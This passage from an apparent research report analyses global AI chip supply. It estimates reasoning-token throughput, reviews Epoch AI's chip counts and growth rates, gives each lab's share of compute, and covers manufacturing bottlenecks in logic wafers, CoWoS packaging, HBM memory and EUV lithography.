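The formulas above also give an estimate for this case. Over a chain of one million tokens, the context averages 500,000 tokens and the cache averages 17.5 GB. To give each user 35 tokens per second, a rack must finish each pass in 28.6 ms. On the corrected figures, latency and reading the weights take 7.9 ms. In the remaining 20.7 ms, the rack can read about 3.6 TB, enough for the caches of about 200 users. It therefore produces about 7,000 tokens per second, and all the racks together produce about 340 million. The table repeats the calculation for shorter chains.

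| Length of each chain | Output tokens per second, all racks | Chains per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 34 billion | 300 billion |
| 100,000 tokens | 3.4 billion | 3 billion |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 340 million | 30 million |

These numbers leave out speculative decoding, which might triple them. The first row also requires some 20,000 users per rack, so it is more of an upper bound than a forecast. Still, 30 million to 90 million chains a day is close enough to 43 million that the simple conversion probably has the right order of magnitude.

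In the last column, the number of chains the chips can complete falls by a factor of 100 each time the chains become ten times as long. This is because each chain contains ten times as many tokens, and each token requires the chips to read ten times as much cache on average. If a model splits its million tokens of thinking into ten separate chains of 100,000, the same chips can therefore serve 300 million queries a day instead of 30 million.

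Kimi K2.6's context holds only about 256,000 tokens, so the model would have to split a million tokens of thinking into several chains or summarize its earlier thinking along the way. Some closed models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accept a million tokens.

The leading models may also need more chip time per token. OpenAI charges 7.5 times as much for GPT-5.5's output as Kimi's developer does for K2.6's. Epoch AI guesses that half of OpenAI's price is profit and that Kimi's developer sells at close to cost. If so, a GPT-5.5 token costs almost four times as much to produce. If chip use rises in proportion, the total falls from 43 million queries a day to 11 or 12 million. The size of that drop depends on the guesses about profit, but leading models plausibly do need more chip time per token. GPT-5.5 scores 8 points higher than K2.6 on Epoch AI's capability index, and the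 newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as K2.6.

If training and experiments take up 60% of computing, as in the reports that Heim mentioned, only 40% of any of these totals is left for users. Epoch AI left out about 60% of the world's computing power. Including it would raise the totals, but by less than those chips' FLOP/s would suggest.

### Why FLOP/s misleads

The alternative to counting H100-equivalents is Li's Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI published on 9 November 2026. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once based on memory size and bandwidth, the speed of communication between chips and support for compact number formats, as well as arithmetic speed.

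The GB300 scores eight times as high as the H200 on this index, though it has only about twice the memory (288 GB against 141 GB) and 1.7 times the bandwidth. This is partly because a model's weights take up a fixed amount of space, however many chips share them.

At the index's context length of 262,000 tokens, each Kimi K2.6 request has a cache of about 9.2 GB. H200s usually come in servers of eight, with 1,128 GB of memory between them. The model's weights take up 500 GB, which leaves room for 68 requests, or between 8 and 9 per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 TB, of which the same weights take up only 2.4%, so it can hold about 30 requests per chip. Memory capacity alone therefore lets a GB300 hold more than three times as many requests as an H200, and its faster memory, faster links and 4-bit arithmetic widen its lead. Kimi K3's weights would need about 1.4 TB in 4-bit format, so they wouldn't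 fit on one H200 server.

Tests on real machines support the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* ranks chips by their output in AgentX, the InferenceX test for agents, when each user receives 50 tokens per second.

| System | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|
| GB300 in a 72-chip rack | 8,047 |
| B300 | 6,083 |
| GB200 in a 72-chip rack | 4,579 |
| B200 | 3,976 |
| AMD MI355X | 1,622 |

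The GB300 and the B300 have the same processor design, so the GB300 rack's 32% lead must come largely from how it connects the chips, though the two systems also ran different serving software. The GB300 beat the GB200 by 76%, more than expected from its 50% advantage in arithmetic speed.

AgentX replays the pattern of recorded coding sessions, including the pauses between turns and the helper agents that a main agent starts. SemiAnalysis notes that the software distributing the work must send each turn of a conversation to the machine that holds its cache, or the benefit of the cache collapses. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T — GB300 NVL72 vs H200*, the results also depend on the size of the cache, the transfer of cached data between machines and the raw speed of the chips, which is all that a FLOP/s figure measures.

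The gap is much larger in Nvidia's own figures than in Li's index. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a test in which a GB300 ran 57.5 agents at once and an H200 ran only 1.4, a 41-fold difference. For the same electrical power, the difference was about 24-fold. Nvidia has an interest in making its new product look good. The ratio also becomes very large when the older chip can barely do the job, as is evidently the case for an H200 running 1.4 agents. The index's eightfold gap is a more cautious basis for estimating world supply.

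### How fast capacity is growing

In its May study, Epoch AI estimated that the arithmetic capacity of the world's chips was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory bandwidth 4.1-fold. In the long run, the slower of the two limits how fast token production can grow. Epoch AI expected long requests to benefit from the faster growth in bandwidth for a while, but its model gave growth of about 3.4-fold a year for both short and long inputs. This is probably because long requests in the model start with nothing in the cache, so the chips spend most of their time on prefill, which depends on arithmetic.

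The index instead assumes that nearly all of the context is already in the cache. This makes memory more important, and the measured growth is faster. According to Li's figures of 18 November 2026, the agentic capacity of all AI chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 was 4.6 times that of all those sold up to the second quarter of 2025. Their capacity for 8-bit arithmetic was 2.6 times as high.

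Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300) account for most of the difference. According to the Russian article, by mid-2026 they provided about 73% of the capacity for agentic work but only 50% of the 8-bit arithmetic. Per unit of arithmetic speed, they therefore contributed 2.7 times as much agentic capacity as other chips. Google's TPUv7 provided another 14% of the capacity, and all other chips, including the H100s and H200s that the industry relied on two years earlier, provided the remaining 13%. So adding every other chip to a count of Blackwells would double the 8-bit FLOP/s but raise capacity on the index by only 37%.

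The 90% range for the growth figure is 4.2- to 5.1-fold. It reflects uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies shipped, but apparently not the possibility that the index itself is wrong. If every chip produced half its predicted output, as the GB300 did with Kimi K3, capacity would still have grown 4.6-fold because the error would cancel out. But if older chips came closer to their predicted speed than new ones, because engineers have had years to improve the older chips' software, real growth would have been slower, at least until the new chips' software caught up.

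Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the 4.6-fold growth of the total. If each quarter's sales keep adding 3.3 times as much as those a year earlier, the total will grow about 3.6-fold over the next year. Even that may be hard, because the move from the H200 to the GB300 was an unusually large step. On Epoch AI's index, a chip from Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, has only about 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300, so more of any increase would have to come from making more chips.

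How much 4.6-fold growth can raise thinking budgets depends on how models use it. If the number of queries stays the same and each query runs several chains side by side, the average budget can also rise 4.6-fold. If each query instead runs one long chain, the compute needed rises with the square of the chain's length, so the chain can become only about 2.1 times as long.

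## How fast is the world's stock of AI chips growing, and who uses it?

No public register lists the world's AI chips, and the companies that design them rarely disclose how many they sell. Epoch AI, the source of most of the chip totals so far, estimates the numbers from company accounts.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia reports each quarter how much it earns from computing hardware for data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers turn that sum into a number of chips:

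$$\text{chips sold} \approx \frac{\text{hardware revenue} \times \text{share earned by that type of chip}}{\text{average price of that type of chip}}$$

The shares come from Nvidia's remarks to investors. For example, Nvidia said that Blackwell chips brought in nearly 70% of this revenue in the quarter to April 2025. Prices are less certain, with published figures for a GB200 ranging from about $30,000 to $49,000. They differ partly because some cover only the chip and others cover its share of the price of a finished rack. Epoch AI assumes $33,000 to $42,000.

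The results can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwells up to October, not counting China. The model estimates 4.3 million H100s and H200s, though the researchers had already taken his figure into account when they set the model's prices for those chips. Its estimate for Blackwells is 2.54 million, about 15% below Huang's figure.

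For Google's TPUs there is one more step. Google buys them from Broadcom, which turns Google's design into a finished chip and orders it from the manufacturer TSMC. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in 2025, of which some $13 billion came from custom processors and perhaps $12 billion of that from Google. To get a price per chip, the researchers add up the cost of the parts and allow for Broadcom's profit. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom about $5,000 to make, which at a 60% margin means a price of $5,000 / (1 − 0.6), or $12,500. (Their median is $12,000.)

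The method can produce large errors when there is little evidence. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, mostly from the size of Amazon's data centers, that there were 2.5 million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million. Estimates for the Chinese company Huawei come from outside analysts, who disagree widely. But both companies have small shares of the total. Nvidia has by far the largest share, and the evidence for its chips is the best.

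The database leaves out several smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired. Retirements matter little so far because most of the computing power is so new. Installation delays matter more, because Epoch AI counts a chip when the buyer receives it, which may be weeks or months before it runs anything. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and happened "within weeks" later that year.

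### The total so far

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026) put the world total at more than 15 million H100e. At full power, those chips alone would draw over 10 GW, about twice New York City's average consumption, and data centers need roughly as much again for everything else. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total at around 20 million H100e by the end of 2025.

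| Chips sold up to | Total in H100e |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1.6 million |
| September 2024 | 5.0 million |
| June 2025 | 12 million |
| September 2025 | 16 million |
| December 2025 | 20 million |
| June 2026 | about 31 million |

The first two rows are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for each type of chip. The last row is based on two calculations. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, and 2.6 times 12 million is about 31 million. Adding two quarters of sales at the recent rate of growth to 20 million gives 33 million, so a little over 30 million is probably about right.

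These figures depend heavily on how long chips take to install. If installation takes three months, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by September, or 16 million H100e. If it takes six months, only 12 million H100e were running.

Voronoi's *Ranked* divides the sales of the last quarter of 2025 by designer.

| Designer | H100e in the quarter | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.96 million | 66% |
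| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Nvidia's share of the accumulated total is about the same, at 13 million of the 20 million. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

### Why the published growth rates differ

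In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity was growing 3.3-fold a year, or doubling every seven months. In October it reported growth of about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months.

Both figures describe the flow of chips, which is what companies sell in a given quarter, rather than the stock, which is everything sold so far. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, quotes the method behind the January figure, which was to fit a trend to the computing power sold each quarter. The two figures cover different periods. The 3.3 covers everything since 2022, while the 2.5 covers only the time since the start of 2024 and so leaves out 2023, when Epoch AI puts growth at roughly sixfold.

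Adding up the individual estimates for a few quarters comes close to all three rates.

| Quarter | H100e sold |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2022 | 71,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2022 | 91,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | 534,000 |
| First quarter of 2024 | 925,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 4.5 million |

Sales grew 5.9-fold from the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023. They grew 4.9-fold over the seven quarters from early 2024 to late 2025, or 2.5-fold a year. Over the whole three and a half years, they grew 63-fold, or 3.3-fold a year. The January figure was therefore a fair average of the surge and the slower period that followed, but a poor predictor of later growth.

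Part of the jump at the start of 2024 occurs because the database only began covering AMD, Amazon and Huawei that quarter. They account for 232,000 of the 925,000. But excluding them from the whole series lowers the long-run rate only from 3.3 to about 3.1, and the other two rates cover periods that don't include this change in coverage.

Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed again since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. That is unsurprising, since there are only about ten quarterly figures and most of them have a wide margin of error. The large slowdown after 2023 is much clearer. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for the trend since 2022, and the recent rate of 2.5 falls below it.

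Sales are also uneven because chips come in generations. Nvidia hadn't recorded any revenue from Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, by the end of its July quarter, though it had begun to ship Rubin by October 2026. The estimates for Nvidia are based on revenue, so they include no Rubin chips, and the apparent slowdown may be a lull before the new generation arrives.

The change from Hopper to Blackwell suggests what could happen with Rubin. In the second and third quarters of 2024, the computing power of Nvidia's sales grew by about 20% a quarter. In the fourth quarter, Nvidia sold fewer H100s and H200s but also its first 200,000 Blackwells, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, and the total computing power it sold rose by nearly 50%. A similar jump from Rubin would lift the measured trend, at least for a quarter or two. If Rubin production starts slowly, the lull will last longer.

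Users feel a slowdown in sales only gradually, because the chips already in place keep working. The growth of the stock over a year is

$$\frac{\text{stock at the end}}{\text{stock at the start}} = 1 + \frac{\text{sales during the year}}{\text{stock at the start}}$$

In 2025 the stock tripled, from a little under 7 million H100e to 20 million, so about two thirds of the computing power at the end of that year was less than a year old. If sales had then stayed at 13.3 million H100e a year, the stock would still have grown by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. For a while the stock grew faster than sales because it was still small relative to new deliveries. Its growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold a year, close to the growth of sales.

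### More chips and faster chips

Sales measured in H100e can grow because companies sell more chips or because each chip is faster, and the two effects multiply. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 65% more than in the second. Their computing power doubled, to 2 million H100e. The average TPU must therefore have become about 21% faster:

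$$2.0 \approx 1.65 \times 1.21$$

On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied effects add up, 72% of the growth came from an increase in the number of chips and the rest from a shift towards more powerful chip models. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom began production shipments of one new model, the TPU 8i, in its third fiscal quarter.

TPU sales grew at a rate of about 2.6-fold a year from the end of 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, much like the industry as a whole. They doubled in the third quarter, a pace that would mean sixteenfold growth over a year, but they were nearly flat in the two quarters before that. Google's figure was 976,000 H100e at the end of 2025 and about a million in the second quarter of 2026.

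Nvidia's growth looks different. In the first quarter of 2024, it sold about 550,000 H100s and H200s, along with some much weaker chips for China. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that by the end of 2025 the H100 brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. If nearly all of the 2.96 million H100e that Nvidia sold in the last quarter of 2025 were Blackwells, it sold about 1.2 million chips that quarter. So the number of chips sold per quarter rose only 2.1-fold, while the speed of each chip rose 2.5-fold.

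But a Blackwell contains two dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating), while an H100 has one. Nvidia's output rose more than fourfold when counted in dies, and each die became only about 1.3 times as fast. Much of the apparent gain in chip speed came from putting more silicon in each package, and that extra silicon still has to be manufactured.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 as part of a scenario about the near future of AI, expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027, with 1.65-fold growth from making more chips and 1.35-fold from better ones. That split resembles the TPU figures and the count of Nvidia's dies. The total was too cautious for 2025, when the stock tripled. (None of these figures include the improvements in memory and networking behind the 4.6-fold growth in agentic inference capacity.)

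### Who uses the chips

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use.

A company that owns AI chips doesn't always give them to its own AI laboratory. Google has about a quarter of the world total, but it assigns about half of its AI computing to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies that use Google's Gemini models. Its laboratory, Google DeepMind, shares the other half with systems such as those that recommend videos.

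Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much AI chip capacity five leading laboratories could use in December 2025. The last column compares the median estimate with the 16 million H100e that were probably running by then.

| Laboratory | H100e (median) | 90% interval | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
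| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together they had about 38% of the running chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had 22%, or 30% if installation takes six months instead of three, which is why Epoch AI gives their share as 20 to 30%. The other chips run recommendation systems, models from smaller developers, open models that anyone can download, and AI for images, biology or robots. The token totals in the last section were calculated as if a large part of the world's chips ran only one language model, but much of that capacity isn't available for thinking unless its owners decide to move it.

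The evidence is best for OpenAI, because it has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts power into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does 2.5 times as much arithmetic. One gigawatt can therefore run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match about 1.2 million H100s. The shift to newer chips explains how OpenAI's computing capacity could grow about 17-fold in two years while its power grew less than tenfold.

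A second estimate, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, is 1.64 million H100e, close to the first. The figure for Anthropic is less certain because it rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on its main competitor. Still, one Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e by the end of 2025, and Anthropic rents many other chips, so a total of around a million H100e is plausible.

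Anthropic is also catching up with OpenAI. Its spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that quarterly rate, it would spend close to $40 billion a year, not far below the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend in 2026.

### Why a laboratory can't outgrow the world forever

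Some of that growth leaves other users with fewer chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center, with about 300,000 H100e. The deal gave Anthropic a quarter more computing power than it had at the end of 2025, without adding to the world's stock of chips.

If a laboratory starts with a share *s*₀ of the world's chips, and its own computing grows by a factor *g* each year while the world's grows by a factor *w*, its share after *t* years is

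$$s(t) = s_0 \left(\frac{g}{w}\right)^t$$

Epoch AI considers a case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's stock of AI chips and increase their holdings fourfold a year, while the world stock grows threefold. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world stock instead grew 2.6-fold a year, its more recent rate, the two companies would need more than all the world's chips before the end of the fourth year. They would reach a limit sooner than that, since Google and Meta are unlikely to give up the chips that run their advertising.

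Once the laboratory's share of the world's chips stops rising, its own stock can grow only as fast as the world's. Its thinking budgets then lose a source of growth independent of chip production. In the example with threefold world growth, the laboratory's annual increase falls from fourfold to threefold. With 2.6-fold world growth, the drop is larger.

The laboratories could avoid this if their orders made the whole industry grow faster, and to some extent they already do. But total investment in AI chips and data centers was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. The largest cloud companies had been increasing their investment by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so the computing power these companies buy has grown roughly 2.2-fold a year. To sustain fourfold growth without gaining share, the laboratories would need investment to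 more than double every year. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI speeds up economic growth dramatically.

### Research, training and serving users

A laboratory also has to decide how many of its chips will answer queries. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve users and half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024 more of it went to research and development, mostly for experiments rather than the final training runs of released models. Anthropic still spent most of its computing budget on research and training in 2025. OpenAI's estimated 2025 share for research and development is a little below the 60% in the reports that Heim mentioned.

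OpenAI's computing budget shifted quickly toward serving users. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* cites an estimate that about a quarter of the company's computing spending in 2024 went to inference, and puts the current share at close to half, if not more. A quarter of 2024's $6.8 billion is $1.7 billion, and half of 2025's $16.3 billion is $8.2 billion. Inference spending therefore grew almost fivefold in a year, while total computing spending grew 2.4-fold. The remaining factor of two came from inference's share of the budget doubling as research's share fell.

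OpenAI has good reason not to go much further in that direction. Much better models will soon succeed today's, and a company that spends nearly all its resources on running current models becomes a cloud provider. *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* argues that AI labs serve users largely to show investors that the next, larger model is worth funding.

The even split depends partly on what counts as OpenAI's computing. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that are probably not in OpenAI's figures. Epoch AI's high estimate is that these chips would add 25% to OpenAI's own fleet, and users' share of the total could then be as much as 60%. Anthropic's figures already include such chips, because it pays for the ones its cloud partners use to run its models.

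Training and inference also overlap more than the accounts suggest. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at each problem, which is the same work as answering users. Adjusting the weights afterwards takes about three times as much arithmetic per token, but generating the attempts can still take up a large part of the time because memory bandwidth slows it down. If developers train a model to think for 100,000 tokens instead of 10,000, every attempt in training gets longer too. Longer thinking therefore raises the demand for chips for both training and inference, and a chip that generates tokens faster helps research as well as users.

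If half of OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 served its roughly one billion users, there would be one H100e for about every 1,150 people. At the speeds estimated in the last section for Kimi K2.6 on Blackwell racks, one H100e generates about 2,300 tokens per second when inputs are 8,000 tokens long and 700 when they are 25,000. If a leading model needs four times as much chip time per token, each user would get roughly 13,000 to 44,000 tokens a day, enough for one to four answers with 10,000 tokens of thinking each. The older chips in OpenAI's fleet would lower that figure, and using smaller models for easy questions would raise it.

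## What limits how many AI chips can be made?

Longer answers for all those users would take more chips, and several companies have to work in sequence to make one. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, uses lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to print the processor's circuits onto silicon discs called wafers. It then cuts each wafer into dies. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and TSMC joins the dies and memory into one package. Other companies then build the packages into racks for a data center, which needs enough electricity to run them.

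Existing factories make AI chips fairly quickly, but enlarging those factories takes years. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies, which do the calculating, about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and packages them about eight weeks before.

Every chip needs fixed amounts of each input, so the scarcest input sets the total:

$$\text{AI chips per quarter} = \min\left(\frac{s_L L}{\ell},\ \frac{s_M M}{m},\ \frac{s_P P}{p}\right)$$

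*L*, *M* and *P* are the world's output of advanced logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging. The lowercase letters below them are the amounts that one chip needs, and each *s* is the share of world output that goes to AI chips. A shortage can therefore ease if manufacturers produce more or if AI companies take a larger share of existing output.

Epoch AI estimated those shares for the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon). The supply figures cover the months when factories were making 2025's chips.

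| Input | World supply | Share used by the four designers |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | 3.2–3.5 million wafers | about 12% |
| HBM | $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| Advanced packaging | 580,000–625,000 wafers | over 90% |

If AI chips had taken every advanced logic wafer, the supply of AI dies would have risen about eightfold. Taking all the HBM would have increased the supply of memory for AI chips by only about a tenth. Phones would still have needed some of the logic wafers, but outbidding other customers for a quarter of theirs would have nearly tripled the number of AI dies. Memory and packaging had no similar capacity to divert from other uses, so their manufacturers had to build more.

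Epoch AI estimated these shares indirectly, using its estimates of chip sales, die size, memory per chip and defect rates to calculate what those chips consumed. An error in any of these inputs would shift the shares, but hardly enough to close a gap between 12% and 90%.

### Logic wafers

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), logic was a softer constraint in 2024 and 2025 because AI companies could outbid makers of phones, PCs and network equipment. The shift has continued. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the company reported that revenue from high-performance computing had risen 20% in a quarter while smartphone revenue had fallen 4%. By the third quarter, high-performance computing brought in 68% of revenue and smartphones 21%, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit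 rises 68.7%* reports. (The first category is broader than AI chips, so these figures show only the direction.)

But AI chips are moving to newer processes, where less capacity is available. The terms 5 nm, 3 nm and 2 nm refer to successive generations of manufacturing technology. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use processes older than 3 nm, but Rubin will use 3 nm, as Google's TPUv7 already does. On the July call, an analyst suggested that demand for 3 nm and newer processes was 30% to 50% above supply. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, declined to give a number but said the gap was very big. In October he still considered it large, according to *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026), a Taiwanese news report from UDN.

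AI companies also need these wafers for ordinary processors (CPUs), which agents use to run code and other tools. TSMC makes CPUs with the same leading-edge technologies as AI accelerators, and it is working out with its customers how to divide the wafers between the two.

Wei told analysts that he believes each customer's forecast is sincere, but that he thinks the total is too high because every chief executive is aggressive. TSMC makes its own estimate of demand before it builds. A large part of the stated shortage may therefore be demand that would disappear if some customers lost business to others.

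TSMC's quickest remedy is to convert 5 nm equipment to 3 nm production, which it is already doing. New factories, or fabs, take longer. The dates below come from UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026).

| Addition | Expected production |
|---|---|
| 2 nm family, total capacity more than doubled | during 2027 |
| Second fab in Arizona | third quarter of 2027 |
| Additional 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2028 |
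| Second fab in Japan, using 3 nm | 2028 |

TSMC is building and equipping about 20 fabs at once, up from four or five in the past, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*. It plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, 70–80% of it in advanced processes, though CEO C.C. Wei said part of this year's increase only covers higher equipment prices.

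Wafer output grows much more slowly than sales of AI computing power. Hardwareluxx's *2 und 3 nm sind die Umsatz- und Gewinnbringer* (2026) reports that TSMC shipped about 4.5 million wafers of all kinds in the third quarter of 2026, roughly 10% more than in the second. TSMC had earlier projected that its combined 3 nm and 5 nm capacity would grow about 25% a year from 2022 to 2027, and its 2 nm capacity about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028. Wei said in July that TSMC had since expanded these plans.

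If AI's use of advanced wafers doubled every year while total capacity grew by 25% a year, AI's share would rise from 12% to more than 50% in about three years. After that, AI companies could at most double their share once more, and they would be bidding against the makers of the most valuable phones and PCs. AI can still take logic capacity from other products, but continued growth could use up most of that reserve before 2030.

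### Lithography machines

TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest circuits, and only ASML makes them. Epoch AI estimates that fab equipment, mostly from ASML, takes 12 to 18 months to arrive. Including installation and getting production running well, a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years.

TSMC said on a call in July that it foresaw no bottleneck to its expansion because it orders from its suppliers well in advance, but that statement covers only the fabs it has already planned. An analyst on the call noted that ASML had just announced it would expand its capacity to make EUV machines for 2028, so a manufacturer that now wants many more machines than it has ordered may have to wait until then. Memory makers also use EUV machines, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK hynix's, which suggests they expect the machines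 to matter for HBM.

ASML's newest type of lithography machine, called high-NA, is unlikely to help make more AI chips soon. It prints only half the usual area at a time, so a manufacturer would have to stitch a large die together from two exposures. TSMC is still working with ASML on the machine's cost and maturity.

### Advanced packaging

TSMC's main packaging method, CoWoS, places logic dies and stacks of HBM side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries the dense wiring between them. Conventional packaging can't fit enough connections into the space. TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry estimates.

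| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Growth in the year (midpoints) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used nearly all the capacity. As TSMC expanded, their share fell to between 80% and 85%. But in July 2026 Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that by October, TSMC's finance chief was promising enough CoWoS capacity to meet demand. That promise is about future capacity, so packaging should still count as a limit in 2026.

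A packaging shortage should be easier to relieve than a shortage of fabs or memory. TSMC spends only 10% to 20% of its investment budget on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined, yet its packaging capacity nearly doubled in 2025. Intel's competing packaging method, EMIB-T, can also help, and Wei said he welcomed it because customers could then buy more of TSMC's wafers. His reason is plausible because packaging brought in only a little over 10% of TSMC's revenue in 2025, according to Statement Dog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

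As packages get larger, CoWoS wafer capacity can double without doubling the number of chips. 周 (2026) reports in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* that TSMC now makes interposers 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine can expose at once, and that more than 98% of them work. Better yields therefore can't add much output. TSMC plans a version 14 times the exposure area for 2028, with room for up to 20 HBM stacks. Each of these packages will take up 2.5 times as much of a CoWoS wafer as a current one, but it will also hold more dies and memory, so computing power per wafer need not fall.

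### Memory

HBM became the tighter bottleneck during 2025. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls closed off that market. The controls freed memory for American designers, who used it almost immediately because new chips such as Nvidia's B300 carry about twice as much as the H200. By the second half of 2025, the four designers were using nearly the entire supply.

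High-bandwidth memory (HBM) accounts for most of the rise in spending on chip components. The four designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and HBM made up about $20 billion of the increase. HBM's share of component spending rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

In 2026 the shortage spread to ordinary memory. HBM is stacked DRAM, the same basic kind of memory that phones, PCs and servers use, and manufacturers can move wafers between products. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) reports that the three suppliers were moving most of their wafer capacity to HBM and server memory. Contract prices for conventional DRAM rose about 90% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

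So the 90% share overstates how fixed the memory supply is. AI companies already buy nearly all the HBM, but they can get more if manufacturers make less memory for phones. Prices partly limit this shift. UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026) quotes an analyst who attributes SK hynix's recent profits mainly to conventional memory rather than HBM. SK hynix expects HBM prices to rise next year and narrow the gap with conventional DRAM, which suggests that conventional DRAM had become the more profitable use of a wafer. AI servers also need conventional DRAM for their CPUs, so moving all DRAM production to HBM would leave those servers short of conventional DRAM.

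SK hynix has nearly half of the HBM market. Its latest results, for the third quarter of 2026, show how much of the boom comes from prices. Revenue rose 32% in one quarter, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026) reports that the company shipped only about 10% more DRAM, while the average price went up by nearly 30%. At 10% a quarter, shipments would grow by 46% a year. The company expects a jump of about 25% in the fourth quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026), but one quarter is not a trend. (These figures cover all DRAM. HBM output can grow faster as its share of the wafers rises.)

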